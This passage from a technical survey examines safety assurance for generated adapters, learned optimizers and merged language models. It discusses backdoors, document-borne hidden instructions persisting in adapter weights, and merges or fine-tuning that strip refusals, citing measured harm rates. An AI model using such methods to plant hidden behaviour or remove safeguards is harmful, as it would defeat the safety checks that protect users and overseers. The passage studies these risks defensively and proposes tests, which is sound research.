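It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program for adding numbers that is wrong on 15% of its inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random $u$, asks the program to add $x + u$ and $y - u$, then repeats this with new values of $u$ and takes the majority answer. An attacker who corrupted the sum $x + y$ gains little, since the user never asks for it directly. The paper proves versions of this for prediction tasks in which the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other structured functions. The method needs no access to the weights and assumes nothing about the model, but it does require the task to have this structure, and it's hard to see which structured function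 would approximate the right answers to a chatbot's users.

### What a smaller output space buys

A developer can also make the family smaller, and how much this helps depends on the restriction and on the bound.

Fixed rank, which most adapter generators already have, helps least. The $3/n$ bound doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on the size of the family. A grid over one of GPT-3's large attention matrices at rank 4 would have 98,304 axes instead of about 151 million, but ten points on each axis would still require $10^{98{,}304}$ tests. Fixed rank can help formal verification, but only if some directions are fixed too. If the matrix $B$ in the adapter $BA$ is the same for every generated adapter, the change to that layer's result is a combination of $B$'s four columns, whatever $A$ is. A verifier can then describe the change with four directions where it might otherwise need 12,288.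 If the generator can choose both matrices, this advantage is lost, and the product $BA$ adds one more multiplication of unknowns.

A limit on the size of the change is more useful. If a change $\Delta$ to a layer has norm at most $\rho$, then

$$\|(W_0 + \Delta)x - W_0 x\| \le \rho\,\|x\|$$

for every input $x$, including one that contains a trigger nobody knows about. Sampling can't provide that. The trouble is depth. If each of forty later layers could at most double a difference, the guaranteed limit at the end is $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, times larger than at the start. The real difference may be tiny, but that would need a separate argument. A size limit also shrinks a grid, and halving the range on each of ten axes at the same spacing saves a factor of about a thousand. It makes a verifier's overestimates tighter as well, although Wurm's result means that small ranges don't remove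 the worst-case difficulty. And since the limit is relative to the base model, staying close to a base model with a backdoor is no protection.

If users can choose only from 100 finished adapters, the developer can test all of them. With the 5% error allowance split 100 ways, each adapter needs 757 prompts without a harmful answer to support a harm rate below 1%, or 75,700 prompts in total. The result covers every reachable model at once, so it holds whichever adapter a user picks and however the mix of users changes. But the harm rate is still an average over prompts, and a user who picks the prompts can raise it. Testing every model becomes impractical if users can combine the 100 adapters freely. Even the twenty-adapter library would require 1,678 clean prompts for each of 1,048,555 combinations, or about 1.8 billion prompts.

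Small menus also have a theoretical advantage against backdoors. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) relates the possibility of defence to the VC dimension of a family of functions, which is the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. A family of $K$ functions can produce at most $K$ patterns, so its VC dimension is at most $\log_2 K$. This limits it to 6 for the menu of 100 and 19 for the million combinations, so even the large library is simple by this measure. But the result assumes that the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, and it puts no limit on the defender's computing time. The paper also shows, under a cryptographic assumption, that some families of ordinary-sized programs have no such defence if the defender must be efficient.

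## Experiments on hypernetworks, generative models of weights and learned optimizers

The sampling bound is only useful if someone runs safety tests on a generator's outputs, and few researchers have. Experiments on hypernetworks mostly measure how well the generated models perform their tasks. Text-to-LoRA is a good place to start because many later adapter generators build on it or use it for comparison.

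### Text-to-LoRA

Text-to-LoRA adapts Mistral-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. A ready-made text encoder turns the task description $c$ into a list of numbers, $e(c)$. The hypernetwork $h_\phi$ is a fairly ordinary feed-forward network. It takes this list together with two learned codes, $u_l$ for the layer and $v_m$ for the type of matrix (query or value), and outputs the two thin matrices of the adapter:

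$$(B_{l,m}, A_{l,m}) = h_\phi\big(e(c),\, u_l,\, v_m\big)$$

The hypernetwork processes all the layers as one batch, so it generates a complete adapter in a single pass. A rank-8 adapter contains about 3.4 million numbers. Most of the hypernetwork's parameters are in its output layer, so Charakorn and colleagues tried three output designs. According to The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training*, the largest version has 55 million parameters and produces both matrices at once. A version with 34 million parameters shares one output layer between the two matrices, and one with 5 million generates the adapter one rank at a time.

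There are two ways to train it. In reconstruction training, someone first trains an ordinary adapter $(B_i, A_i)$ for each task $i$, and the hypernetwork learns to reproduce those numbers from the task's description:

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \big\| h_\phi(c_i) - (B_i, A_i) \big\|$$

The alternative skips the ready-made adapters and trains the hypernetwork directly on the task loss:

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta_0 + h_\phi(c_i)}(x),\, y\big)\Big]$$

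Here $D_i$ is the set of worked examples for task $i$, and $\theta_0$ stands for the frozen base weights.

Reconstruction works well for tasks the hypernetwork was trained on. Charakorn and colleagues trained one on nine existing adapters, and its copies matched the originals on the corresponding tests. On unseen tasks, reconstruction training averaged 61.8%, against 66.3% for training through the task loss. They attribute the difference to the second method grouping similar tasks together. An adapter's numbers are also not unique, which probably contributes. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$, the product $(BM)(M^{-1}A)$ equals $BA$, so two adapters that do exactly the same thing can have numbers that look unrelated, and a network trained to copy those numbers has to fit both.

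One advantage of reconstruction for safety assurance is that a reviewer can test the original adapters. The results apply only partly to the reconstructed copies, since Charakorn and colleagues describe the compression as lossy, but the reviewer can still compare each copy with its original. This comparison isn't possible for an adapter generated for an unseen task, because it has no original.

The main version of the system in *LoRA Adapters On Tap* learned from 479 tasks, such as answering physics questions and solving word problems. The paper reports average accuracy on ten standard benchmarks, but compares the system with ordinary task-specific adapters on only eight of them.

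| Setup | Ten benchmarks | Eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| Base model, task description in the prompt | 60.6% | not given |
| One adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3% | 71.9% |
| Text-to-LoRA | 67.7% | 73.9% |
| Separate adapter trained on each benchmark's task | not given | 75.8% |

Text-to-LoRA received only a description of each task, so coming within two points of adapters trained on the actual tasks is impressive. But the single adapter trained on all the training data, which ignores the description, already provides 10.5 of the 11.9 points that Text-to-LoRA gains over the plain prompt. Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025) reran both in *Zhyper* and got 66.4% and 65.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

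This suggests that much of what the generator adds may be the same whatever the description. If so, a safety fault in the common part would show up in nearly every adapter, and a few tests would find it. A fault that depends on the description would be much harder to find. Charakorn and colleagues found that adapters made from mismatched descriptions scored lower, so the description does have some effect. The Decoder also reports that vague wording hurts performance and that results depend on how close a new task is to the training tasks.

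Two wordings of the same task can produce models of different quality, so they count as separate experimental conditions. Abdalla and colleagues used three descriptions per benchmark and averaged the results. Averaging is a sensible way to estimate typical accuracy, but assessing safety would also require the result for the worst wording.

The abstract, conference slides and project page for Text-to-LoRA contain no safety measurements. According to the slides, training preserves the base model's useful capabilities because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. This is true in the sense that removing the adapter restores the original model. But while the adapter is attached, nothing in the method stops it from making the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The benchmarks would not reveal this because they consist of questions the model is supposed to answer.

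### From task descriptions to documents and repositories

Zhyper extends the condition to descriptions of cultures. Its design is also interesting for assurance, because Abdalla and colleagues generate much less. They train one pair of matrices $A$ and $B$ for each adapted matrix and use the same pair for every condition. The hypernetwork produces only $r$ scaling factors $z_k$:

$$\Delta W(c) = B\,\mathrm{diag}\big(z(c)\big)\,A = \sum_{k=1}^{r} z_k(c)\, b_k a_k^\top$$

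The vectors $b_k$ and $a_k$ are the columns of $B$ and the rows of $A$. At rank 8, with two adapted matrices in each of Mistral's 32 layers, this comes to 512 numbers per condition, compared with 3.4 million for Text-to-LoRA. Average accuracy fell by half a point, to 65.9%, and the system has 26 times fewer trainable parameters.

Every output is therefore a mixture of the same 512 fixed changes. Fixed directions like these make formal verification easier, although a model of this size is still far too large to verify. A tester could at least vary the strength of each change separately and check whether the model stops refusing requests it should refuse. This test would miss faults that appear only when changes are combined.

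For the cultural version, Abdalla and colleagues collected questions and top-voted answers from Reddit communities such as r/AskAGerman, covering 14 countries and 5 wider regions. A language model wrote the cultural descriptions, which mix stereotypical traits with commands like "Write like a German". On the multiple-choice half of a cultural knowledge test, accuracy rose from 55.9% for the base model to 68.8%, and was 67.8% for countries absent from the training data. On a harder true-or-false version, accuracy rose less, from 32.4% to 38.0%.

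The test measures whether a model knows facts such as what people in Egypt eat for breakfast, not how it talks about Egyptians. Abdalla and colleagues did not filter the Reddit data for political correctness or accuracy, and they acknowledge that some of it may be harmful. They mention political orientation as a possible condition, but their experiments cover only countries and regions.

The stated reason for changing weights is that prompting can't reliably overcome tendencies from the pre-training and alignment data. Overcoming these tendencies seems harmless when they concern a national cuisine, but the tendency to refuse dangerous requests also comes from alignment data. A method that works better than a prompt on cuisine might also work better at overcoming refusals.

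*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepts almost any coherent text as input. It appends 148 memory slots to the document and runs it through the base model, Qwen3-8B, with an additional trained adapter. The slots' contents at every layer then go to a small transformer, which exchanges information between layers and produces a rank-8 adapter for all the main weight matrices. By the paper's sizing formula, the generated adapter has about 606,000 numbers per layer, or about 22 million in total.

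The training starts with 6 billion tokens of general text, then moves to questions and answers. In half of the general-text exercises, the model has to write out the whole document using only the adapter. In the other half, the hypernetwork receives a document with the last 10% to 30% missing, and the model must still produce all of it. Training the model to write out whole documents from the adapter makes the adapter a compressed copy of the document, so an operator who shares an adapter made from private files may also be sharing their contents.

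SHINE generates weights in 0.3 seconds, compared with 29.3 seconds for ordinary fine-tuning on the same documents. On a test with several questions per document, SHINE had an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 55.6, compared with 33.0 for fine-tuning and 69.4 for putting the document in the prompt. SHINE falls further behind prompting as the text gets longer. On one reading test, its score fell from 63.6 on the original passages to 37.5 when distractors lengthened them to about 2,000 tokens, while the model with the text in its prompt stayed near 85.

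These scores matter for the idea of converting standing safety instructions into adapters, because an adapter may contain only part of a rule that a prompt would include in full every time. On the same reading test, Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5% of the score achieved with the text in the prompt. A developer should therefore test each rule after converting it. The figure does not predict what share of safety rules would survive conversion, since answering questions about a passage is a different skill from obeying it.

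Code language models have a similar need for background information, because a function's behaviour can depend on files elsewhere in the project. Hotsko, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code2LoRA*, generate an adapter from a whole repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project. A frozen encoder turns each file into 1,024 numbers $f_i$. The repository's code is a weighted average of these, followed by the largest value in each position:

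$$e = \Big[\sum_i w_i f_i\,;\ \max_i f_i\Big]$$

The hypernetwork expands these 2,048 numbers into a rank-16 adapter and uses the same matrices in all 28 layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The task was to fill in the expected value in a software test. On repositories absent from training, the adapted model was right 63.8% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the base model and 47.4% for a single adapter shared by all repositories. On repositories included in training, it was right 66.2% of the time, slightly better than the 64.0% for adapters made separately for each repository.

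A second version of Code2LoRA follows a project as it changes. It keeps a running state $z_t$ and combines it with each new change $e_t$ to the code:

$$z_t = \mathrm{GRU}(e_t,\, z_{t-1})$$

A GRU is a standard network for processing sequences. The current adapter depends on $z_t$, so it is now conditioned on the project's whole history. Accuracy on unseen repositories was 60.3%, about five points higher than with a shared adapter.

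Other systems accept a wider range of inputs. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses a generator that turns documents into weights for all layers jointly, and *Parametric Skills* (2026) turns written descriptions of skills into adapters. In *vSFT* (2026), a supervisor's spoken or written feedback repeatedly changes an agent's weights during use.

### Untrusted text as a lasting change to the weights

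A hypernetwork can generate an adapter from a task description, which the person who wants the adapter usually writes. It can also use a repository, which may have hundreds of contributors, or a document, which may come from anyone. Instructions hidden in web pages and files can already divert a language model from what its user asked for. In an ordinary chat, they work only while they are in the prompt, where a filter can inspect them, and they disappear with the conversation. An adapter made from the same text can affect every later conversation that uses it, including those of people who never saw the document.

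How much of such an instruction would survive the conversion is an empirical question, but there is at least one reason to take the possibility seriously. Doc-to-LoRA is trained to make the adapted model answer as the original would with the document in its prompt, which includes following any instruction that the original would have followed. The hypernetwork has no separate signal for which parts of a document are facts to remember and which are instructions to ignore.

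In an experiment unrelated to security, Charakorn and colleagues hid one sentence containing a four-digit number in long stretches of distracting text, generated an adapter from the whole text and asked the model for the number. Accuracy was close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, although the training texts had at most 256. One sentence in a document the length of a short book can therefore reach the weights intact. However, the generator was trained specifically to find such numbers, so a general-purpose one may be less precise, and a number is easier to store than a change of behaviour.

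In Code2LoRA, the second half of the vector representing a repository holds the largest value across files in each position, so a single unusual file can affect it however many other files there are. In the version with a running state, if a maintainer deletes a bad file, the state is updated with the deletion as another change, and the formula does not guarantee that this cancels the change that added the file. To be sure the file's effect is gone, an operator would have to rebuild the state from a history without the file, which is the kind of recomputation that Hotsko and colleagues designed the running state to avoid.

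Some of these problems are manageable. *vSFT* points out that operators can store and edit adapters as text and turn them into weights only when needed. An operator who keeps the source text, the generator's version and the adapter together can trace a strange behaviour to its source, delete the adapter and generate a new one. This no longer works once someone merges the adapter into the base weights and discards the original.

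### Missing refusal tests

No published work appears to compare a model's harm rate before and after attaching an adapter from a generator built for ordinary tasks, documents or code. The two clear cases of harmfulness testing, Compliance2LoRA and *HyperSafe* (2026), involve hypernetworks meant to improve safety. *HyperSafe* uses one to restore safety to fine-tuned models. SHINE reports tests of text reconstruction and question answering, and its impact statement highlights no particular consequence of the work.

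The gap is a little surprising because the test would need only an existing set of harmful prompts and a generator that makes adapters in under a second. My guess is that researchers think of these systems as a way to store information, and so see safety as a matter for the base model.

A useful experiment needs more than a before-and-after comparison, since merely putting a document in the prompt can make a model more compliant. Suppose the base model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests, and to 3% with a certain manual in its prompt. With an adapter generated from the manual, the rate is 9%, and with one generated from a bland encyclopedia article, it is 8%. These invented figures would show that most of the damage comes from the generator, not the manual. Screening documents would then be nearly useless, and the developer would have to retrain the generator.

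### Adapters for any subset of a safety policy

*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses a hypernetwork to control safety behaviour directly. A company may want its rules to vary with, for example, a user's country or age. With $n$ policies there are $2^n$ possible subsets, too many to train a model for each. Putting the active policies in the prompt works, but it makes every request longer. In the paper's measurements, requests averaged about 2,082 tokens with the policies in the prompt and 577 with an adapter generated by the hypernetwork.

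The researchers wrote eight policies on subjects such as violence, self-harm, privacy and misinformation. A frozen encoder turns each policy into a list of numbers, and an attention layer combines the lists into one. To switch a policy off, the operator masks it so that the attention layer ignores it. The generator then produces a single set of adapter matrices, which every layer of the base model shares. The two base models were small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek R1, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

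The training data were each base model's answers to harmful prompts when it was shown all the policies, all except the relevant one, only the relevant one, or none. The generator learned to reproduce these answers from the corresponding masks. A second stage used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the relevant policy was on, the preferred answer was the one the model wrote when shown that policy. When it was off, the preference was reversed, so the generator also learned to make the model less compliant on request.

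With all policies on, a separate safety classifier judged these shares of answers safe:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Policies in the prompt | 87.5% | 93.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on policy reasoning | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| Compliance2LoRA | 90.1% | 97.6% |

A generated adapter can make a model considerably safer, at least on prompts similar to its training data. The larger model still gave unsafe answers to 2.4% of the prompts, which would fail a 1% limit. None of the tables includes accuracy on ordinary tasks or refusals of harmless requests, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from refusing more often in general.

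For an output family, it matters more whether the generator handles subsets it never trained on. The training masks had all eight policies on, all off, exactly one off or exactly one on, which covers 18 of the 256 subsets. Pathmanathan and Huang tested three new subsets, each with two of the misinformation, privacy and sexual content policies off. A language model counted how many of the reasoning traces explicitly discussed each policy. The counts for the 7-billion-parameter model were as follows.

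| Policies switched off | Misinformation | Privacy | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 266 | 172 | 97 |
| Misinformation and privacy | 61 | 81 | 100 |
| Misinformation and sexual content | 75 | 183 | 62 |
| Privacy and sexual content | 359 | 79 | 66 |

Mentions of the disabled policies always fell, so the generator did learn something it could apply to new combinations. But with the sexual content policy disabled, about two thirds of its mentions remained. Disabling the privacy and sexual content policies together also raised mentions of misinformation by about 35%, although that policy's setting had not changed. The other methods had side effects too. For example, removing the same two policies from the prompt cut mentions of misinformation from 226 to 143.

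Counting how often a model mentions a policy is a weak substitute for measuring harm. Pathmanathan and Huang note that answers about sexual content stayed safe after the model stopped reasoning about that policy, presumably because the base model already refused such requests. A model could also discuss a policy at length and then break it. The experiments tested only three of the 238 policy subsets absent from training and never changed the wording of a policy, so they don't show what happens when an operator writes a ninth policy.

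The design counts a drop in safety as success when the operator has switched a policy off, which complicates assurance. The claim that no reachable output is unsafe can't hold for such a generator unless someone restricts the masks. An operator could keep certain policies permanently on, which would be simple to enforce. But if the mask depends on a user's stated age, a child who enters a false birthday gets the adult adapter.

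UnHype is a hypernetwork for image generators. Its adapters are meant to remove a concept, such as an object or a type of explicit image, so that the model can no longer produce it. Compliance2LoRA instead changes when a model uses its knowledge, so the two methods should be tested differently. For a removed concept, tests should check whether indirect descriptions still bring it back and whether related concepts survive, because an adapter that removes nudity could also ruin pictures of swimmers.

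### Generative models of weights

A hypernetwork gives one adapter per condition, while a weight-space generative model gives a different draw each time. The common design is latent diffusion. An encoder first compresses a set of trained weights $W$ into a much shorter list $z$, and a decoder learns to turn $z$ back into working weights. The diffusion model works on the short lists. During training it receives a noisy version,

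$$z_t = \sqrt{1-\sigma_t^2}\; z + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of it there is, and it learns to predict $\epsilon$. To generate a network, the diffusion model produces a new short list from noise, and the decoder turns it into weights.

The number of weights that generative models can produce has grown quickly. In *Neural Network Diffusion* (2024), Wang, Xu and colleagues generated small parts of image classifiers, such as the 2,048 parameters in two normalisation layers, and left the remaining weights fixed. By 2025, the method in *Recurrent Diffusion for Large-Scale Parameter Generation* could generate complete networks with hundreds of millions of parameters. It split the weights into pieces and used a recurrent network to keep the pieces consistent. By 2026, researchers were also using latent diffusion to produce language-model adapters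 from task descriptions.

Researchers mainly evaluate generated networks for accuracy, which they measure by running the network on its task, and for novelty. Novelty is harder to measure because adding a little noise to an existing network also produces new weights. Researchers can look for near-copies by comparing which test images two networks get wrong, since networks that make the same mistakes are probably near-copies.

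In *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined four well-known methods and found that they mostly memorise. The methods produced replicas of their training networks or, at best, simple blends of them. They were also no better than adding noise to existing weights, or averaging them, at producing accurate networks that differed from the existing ones.

This is disappointing for anyone who wants new networks, but it makes safety testing easier. If a generator only reproduces the 300 networks in its training set, its outputs are effectively those 300, and a developer can test them all. This advantage disappears as the methods improve, and even now it doesn't extend to the blends. A generator that copies its training data would also presumably copy a backdoored network as faithfully as a clean one, and few of the millions of trained networks that *Position* counts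 as potential training data come with a safety record.

### Learned optimizers

A learned optimizer has to go through its own training, called meta-training, before it can train anything else. The developer picks a collection of tasks $T$, lets the optimizer $f_\phi$ train a small network on each for $K$ steps, and adjusts $\phi$ to improve the results:

$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_T\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_T(\theta_t)\Big]$$

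Here $\theta_t$ stands for the small network's weights after $t$ steps. Meta-training takes a lot of compute because evaluating $\phi$ once requires an entire training run. Developers therefore use small networks and short runs, and hope the optimizer also works on large networks and long runs.

Learned optimizers have often failed on tasks unlike those they were trained on. In an early study from 2016, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that their optimizer beat standard methods on networks similar to those it was trained on, but failed when they changed the networks' activation function to ReLU. VeLO, a 2022 attempt to solve this problem with scale, used about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (a TPU is Google's AI chip). It worked on a wide range of tasks without tuning, but did poorly on models much larger than those it was trained on.

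A simple example shows why failures can be so abrupt. Let the loss be $\tfrac{h}{2}\theta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, and suppose the optimizer has in effect learned to take steps of 0.1 times the gradient. Each step multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - 0.1h$. Training finishes in one step when $h = 10$, but when $h = 30$ the factor is −2, so the error doubles in size with each step and is about a million times larger after 20.

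Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein used this kind of analysis in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (2022) to design a more stable optimizer, STAR. They added a conventional update term to the learned one and rescaled the learned part using gradient statistics, much as Adam does. STAR also worked on tasks quite unlike those in its meta-training. Its stability limits one easily noticed kind of failure, in which training diverges. More recent work has concentrated on reducing the compute needed for meta-training. Celo, from Moudgil and colleagues (2025), needed only 24 GPU-hours of meta-training and outperformed tuned standard optimizers on a varied set of unseen tasks.

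An older experiment is more informative for safety. In *Using Learned Optimizers to Make Models Robust to Input Noise* (2019), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues meta-trained an optimizer to produce image classifiers that still work on noisy images. Classifiers trained with it were more robust to Gaussian noise than those trained with Adam, including at noise levels not used in meta-training. When the researchers aimed for robustness to many types of corruption, the results were mixed, with improvements on about half of the held-out types.

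A learned optimizer can give a model a property that a reviewer would not find by looking at the training data. Someone who controls the meta-training objective could in principle use this to instill a harmful property instead of a useful one such as robustness to noise. A customer who checked only the data and the final loss would be unlikely to notice.

None of these optimizer studies measured refusals, harmful answers or backdoors in the models they trained. There seems to be no published test of how a learned optimizer affects a chat model's safety. One could fine-tune the same model on the same data with Adam and with a learned optimizer, stop training at the same loss, and compare the resulting models' harm rates over several runs. The noise experiment suggests the rates might differ.

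## Experiments on merging models and combining adapters

Researchers have tested merged models for harmful answers far more often than adapters from hypernetworks or models trained by learned optimizers. The results appear to conflict. Some groups find that merged models refuse harmful requests about as reliably as their source models, while others find that merging removes much of the effect of safety training. Simple arithmetic shows how a merged model can be unsafe even when each of its components has passed its safety tests.

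### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Suppose two adapters change the same frozen matrix, one by $B_1A_1$ and the other by $B_2A_2$, and each has passed a safety test. Someone who wants both skills in one adapter of the same rank might average the factors, so that $B = \tfrac12(B_1+B_2)$ and $A = \tfrac12(A_1+A_2)$. The layer uses the product of the two, which is

$$BA = \tfrac14\big(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\big)$$

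The terms $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$ are the changes that testers examined, at a quarter of their original strength. The cross terms $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$ are in neither adapter, so no test of either adapter covered them. They map the input features that one adapter uses to the outputs that the other changes.

In the smallest possible case, one adapter copies input 1 to output 1 and the other copies input 2 to output 2. Averaging their factors gives

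$$BA = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

so input 1 now reaches output 2 as strongly as it reaches output 1. If input 1 stood for "this is a question about medication" and output 2 for "invent vivid details", a medical adapter and a storytelling adapter would have produced a model that makes things up about medication. Averaging $k$ adapters this way gives $k^2$ products, of which testers have seen $k$. With twenty adapters, 380 of the 400 products are new.

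The cross terms also depend on which of the many equivalent pairs of factors an adapter uses. No behavioural test can detect this choice, so two adapters with identical test reports can give different merges. For example, flipping the sign of every number in both $B_2$ and $A_2$ leaves $B_2A_2$ unchanged but reverses both cross terms. If someone averages the factors of an adapter with those of its flipped copy, they cancel and the merged adapter does nothing.

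Adding the products instead of the factors avoids cross terms, and merging with task vectors does this automatically. The parts can still interact, though, because the units inside a network respond to totals. Take a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1.5)$, so that it fires only when its input $z$ is above 1.5. On some prompt the base model supplies 0 and each adapter adds 1:

| Adapters attached | Input $z$ | Output |
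|---|---|---|
| Either one alone | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 0.5 |

If this unit pushes the model towards answering a harmful request, each adapter passes its test alone, but the pair fails. The result also depends on the merging coefficients. When both coefficients are $\lambda$, the unit's input is $2\lambda$, and it fires only if $\lambda$ is above 0.75. The merged model would correctly pass a test at $\lambda = 0.5$, but that result wouldn't show that it is safe at $\lambda = 1$.

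Refusals can disappear in the same way. Suppose a unit with the same threshold helps to trigger refusals, and a harmful prompt gives it an input of 2. One adapter lowers this to 1.7, which is still enough to activate it. Two such adapters together lower it to 1.4, and the unit no longer activates, even if both were trained only on harmless data such as spreadsheets. A real refusal presumably depends on many units, so the loss may be more gradual.

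There is also a mathematical reason to expect many merges to be uneventful. Song and Zheng give a bound for the average of two models. If the loss $\mathcal{L}$ never curves more sharply than some constant $K$, then

$$\mathcal{L}\Big(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big) \le \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)}{2} + \frac{K}{8}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$$

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, derive a similar bound for a network's internal features at any point between two models. Both bounds grow with the square of the distance between the models, so halving the distance cuts them to a quarter. If the loss measured failures to refuse, the bound would limit how much harm averaging two safe models could add. But $K$ is as hard to find for a large language model as the Lipschitz constant $L$. The bound also covers only models on the line between the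 two originals, and adding two task vectors at full strength, as in the threshold example, produces a model off that line.

### Merges tested with fixed prompts

Most experiments use a static test, which is a fixed list of harmful requests. The most reassuring result from such a test is a control experiment by Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*. They fine-tuned each of six chat models on five ordinary datasets, covering general instructions, programming and school mathematics, and merged the results in pairs, giving ten merges per chat model. They then tested the merges on AdvBench, a standard list of blunt harmful instructions, without disguising the requests. The average attack success rate was between 0.0 and 0.04, depending on the chat model. The paper defines the rate as a fraction, so the highest figure would be 4%, but its main results table prints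 0.0 for all six models.

So merging alone does not make refusals collapse. But these conditions were favourable, because every component still refused harmful requests before the merge and the fine-tuning had been light, with a single pass through each dataset.

The benchmark *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) varied the conditions more systematically, using 120 merges built from three chat models, two components, four merging methods and five coefficients between 0.2 and 1. One component was an ordinary mathematics adapter, and the other was a public "uncensored" version of the same chat model with its refusals removed. The static test had 400 harmful requests, and an answer counted as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed. The ranges below cover all the methods and coefficients.

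| Chat model | Unmerged | Merged with mathematics | Merged with uncensored version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 8.3–18.0% | 24.2–61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 6.0–8.3% | 17.7–55.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 50.0–66.5% | 50.7–65.2% |

The merging method hardly mattered, as the four methods came within 3.5 percentage points of each other at any given coefficient. Which component was merged mattered a great deal for Qwen and Llama. But for Mistral, which was already poor at refusing before the merge, the mathematics adapter did about as much damage as the uncensored model. A developer who has safely merged a mathematics adapter into one chat model therefore can't assume that a similar merge will be safe with another.

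The mathematics merges of Qwen and Llama look safer than the originals, but Ma and colleagues attribute this largely to the judges. Most of the difference came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and it disappeared when they checked whether the answers actually reproduced the text.

### Merging to undo the damage from fine-tuning

Merging can also restore refusals. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, start from the common finding that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. They then merge the fine-tuned model with the chat model it came from:

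$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{chat}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

This keeps only a fraction $\lambda$ of the change that fine-tuning made. The threshold example suggests why it might work. If fine-tuning lowers a refusal unit's input from 2 to 1.4, the unit stops firing, but half of that change lowers the input only to 1.7, and the unit still fires. A skill that doesn't depend on inputs close to a threshold could still work quite well with half the change.

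They fine-tuned three chat models on four tasks, three times each, and tested them on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, a list of 330 harmful instructions in eleven categories. The results below are for Llama-3-8B, which gave harmful answers to 1.2% of the HEx-PHI instructions before any fine-tuning.

| Task | Harmful answers, fine-tuned | Harmful answers, merged | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, merged |
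|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.4% | 6.4% | 67.8% | 69.2% |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 4.1% | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Programming | 11.7% | 4.3% | 74.2% | 75.3% |
| Using software tools | 3.5% | 2.4% | 0.899 | 0.927 |

The scores below 1 measure similarity to reference answers. In the medical case, merging removed nine tenths of the harmful answers without reducing task performance. Across the three chat models, the rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI fell in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task and rose slightly in the other two. Llama's rate after merging was still two to five times what it had been before fine-tuning.

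More elaborate merging methods did much worse on the medical task, leaving the harm rate at 23% to 24%. Ma and colleagues found that different methods gave nearly the same results, but they compared them at equal coefficients. Farn and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each method, by its score on the task, so the poor results may come from larger coefficients and have little to do with the methods. Choosing $\lambda$ without looking at safety is realistic, since a company adapting a chat model will usually tune for the task. But a slightly better task score can then come with a much higher harm rate, which nobody will notice unless they test for it.

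### The sweep from chat model to base model

The same merging formula has the opposite effect when the other model never had the safety training. A chat model begins as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and becomes an assistant through instruction tuning. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that instruction tuning makes models badly overconfident, a side effect that some developers want to reverse. For Gemma-3-12B, the calibration error (roughly, the gap between how sure a model is and how often it is right) rose from 0.02 to 0.53 on a difficult knowledge test. Merging the chat model halfway back to the base model cut the error to 0.27 and raised accuracy from 39.8% to 44.1%, which was higher than the accuracy of either original model.

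To see how this affects safety, they tested merges at nine points between the base and chat models for two model families. A $\lambda$ of 0 is the base model and a $\lambda$ of 1 is the chat model. ToxiGen measures toxic language, and higher scores are safer. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, and lower scores are safer. The table also gives Gemma's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

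| $\lambda$ | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Gemma, IFEval | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Most of the safety loss happens between $\lambda = 1$, the chat model, and $\lambda = 0.9$. By that point, Gemma had lost 28 of the 43 ToxiGen points that separate the chat model from the base, and Qwen had lost its entire advantage over its base. Gemma's instruction-following score had dropped by less than one point. A developer who checked the merged model only on ordinary tasks would find it practically unchanged except for better calibration.

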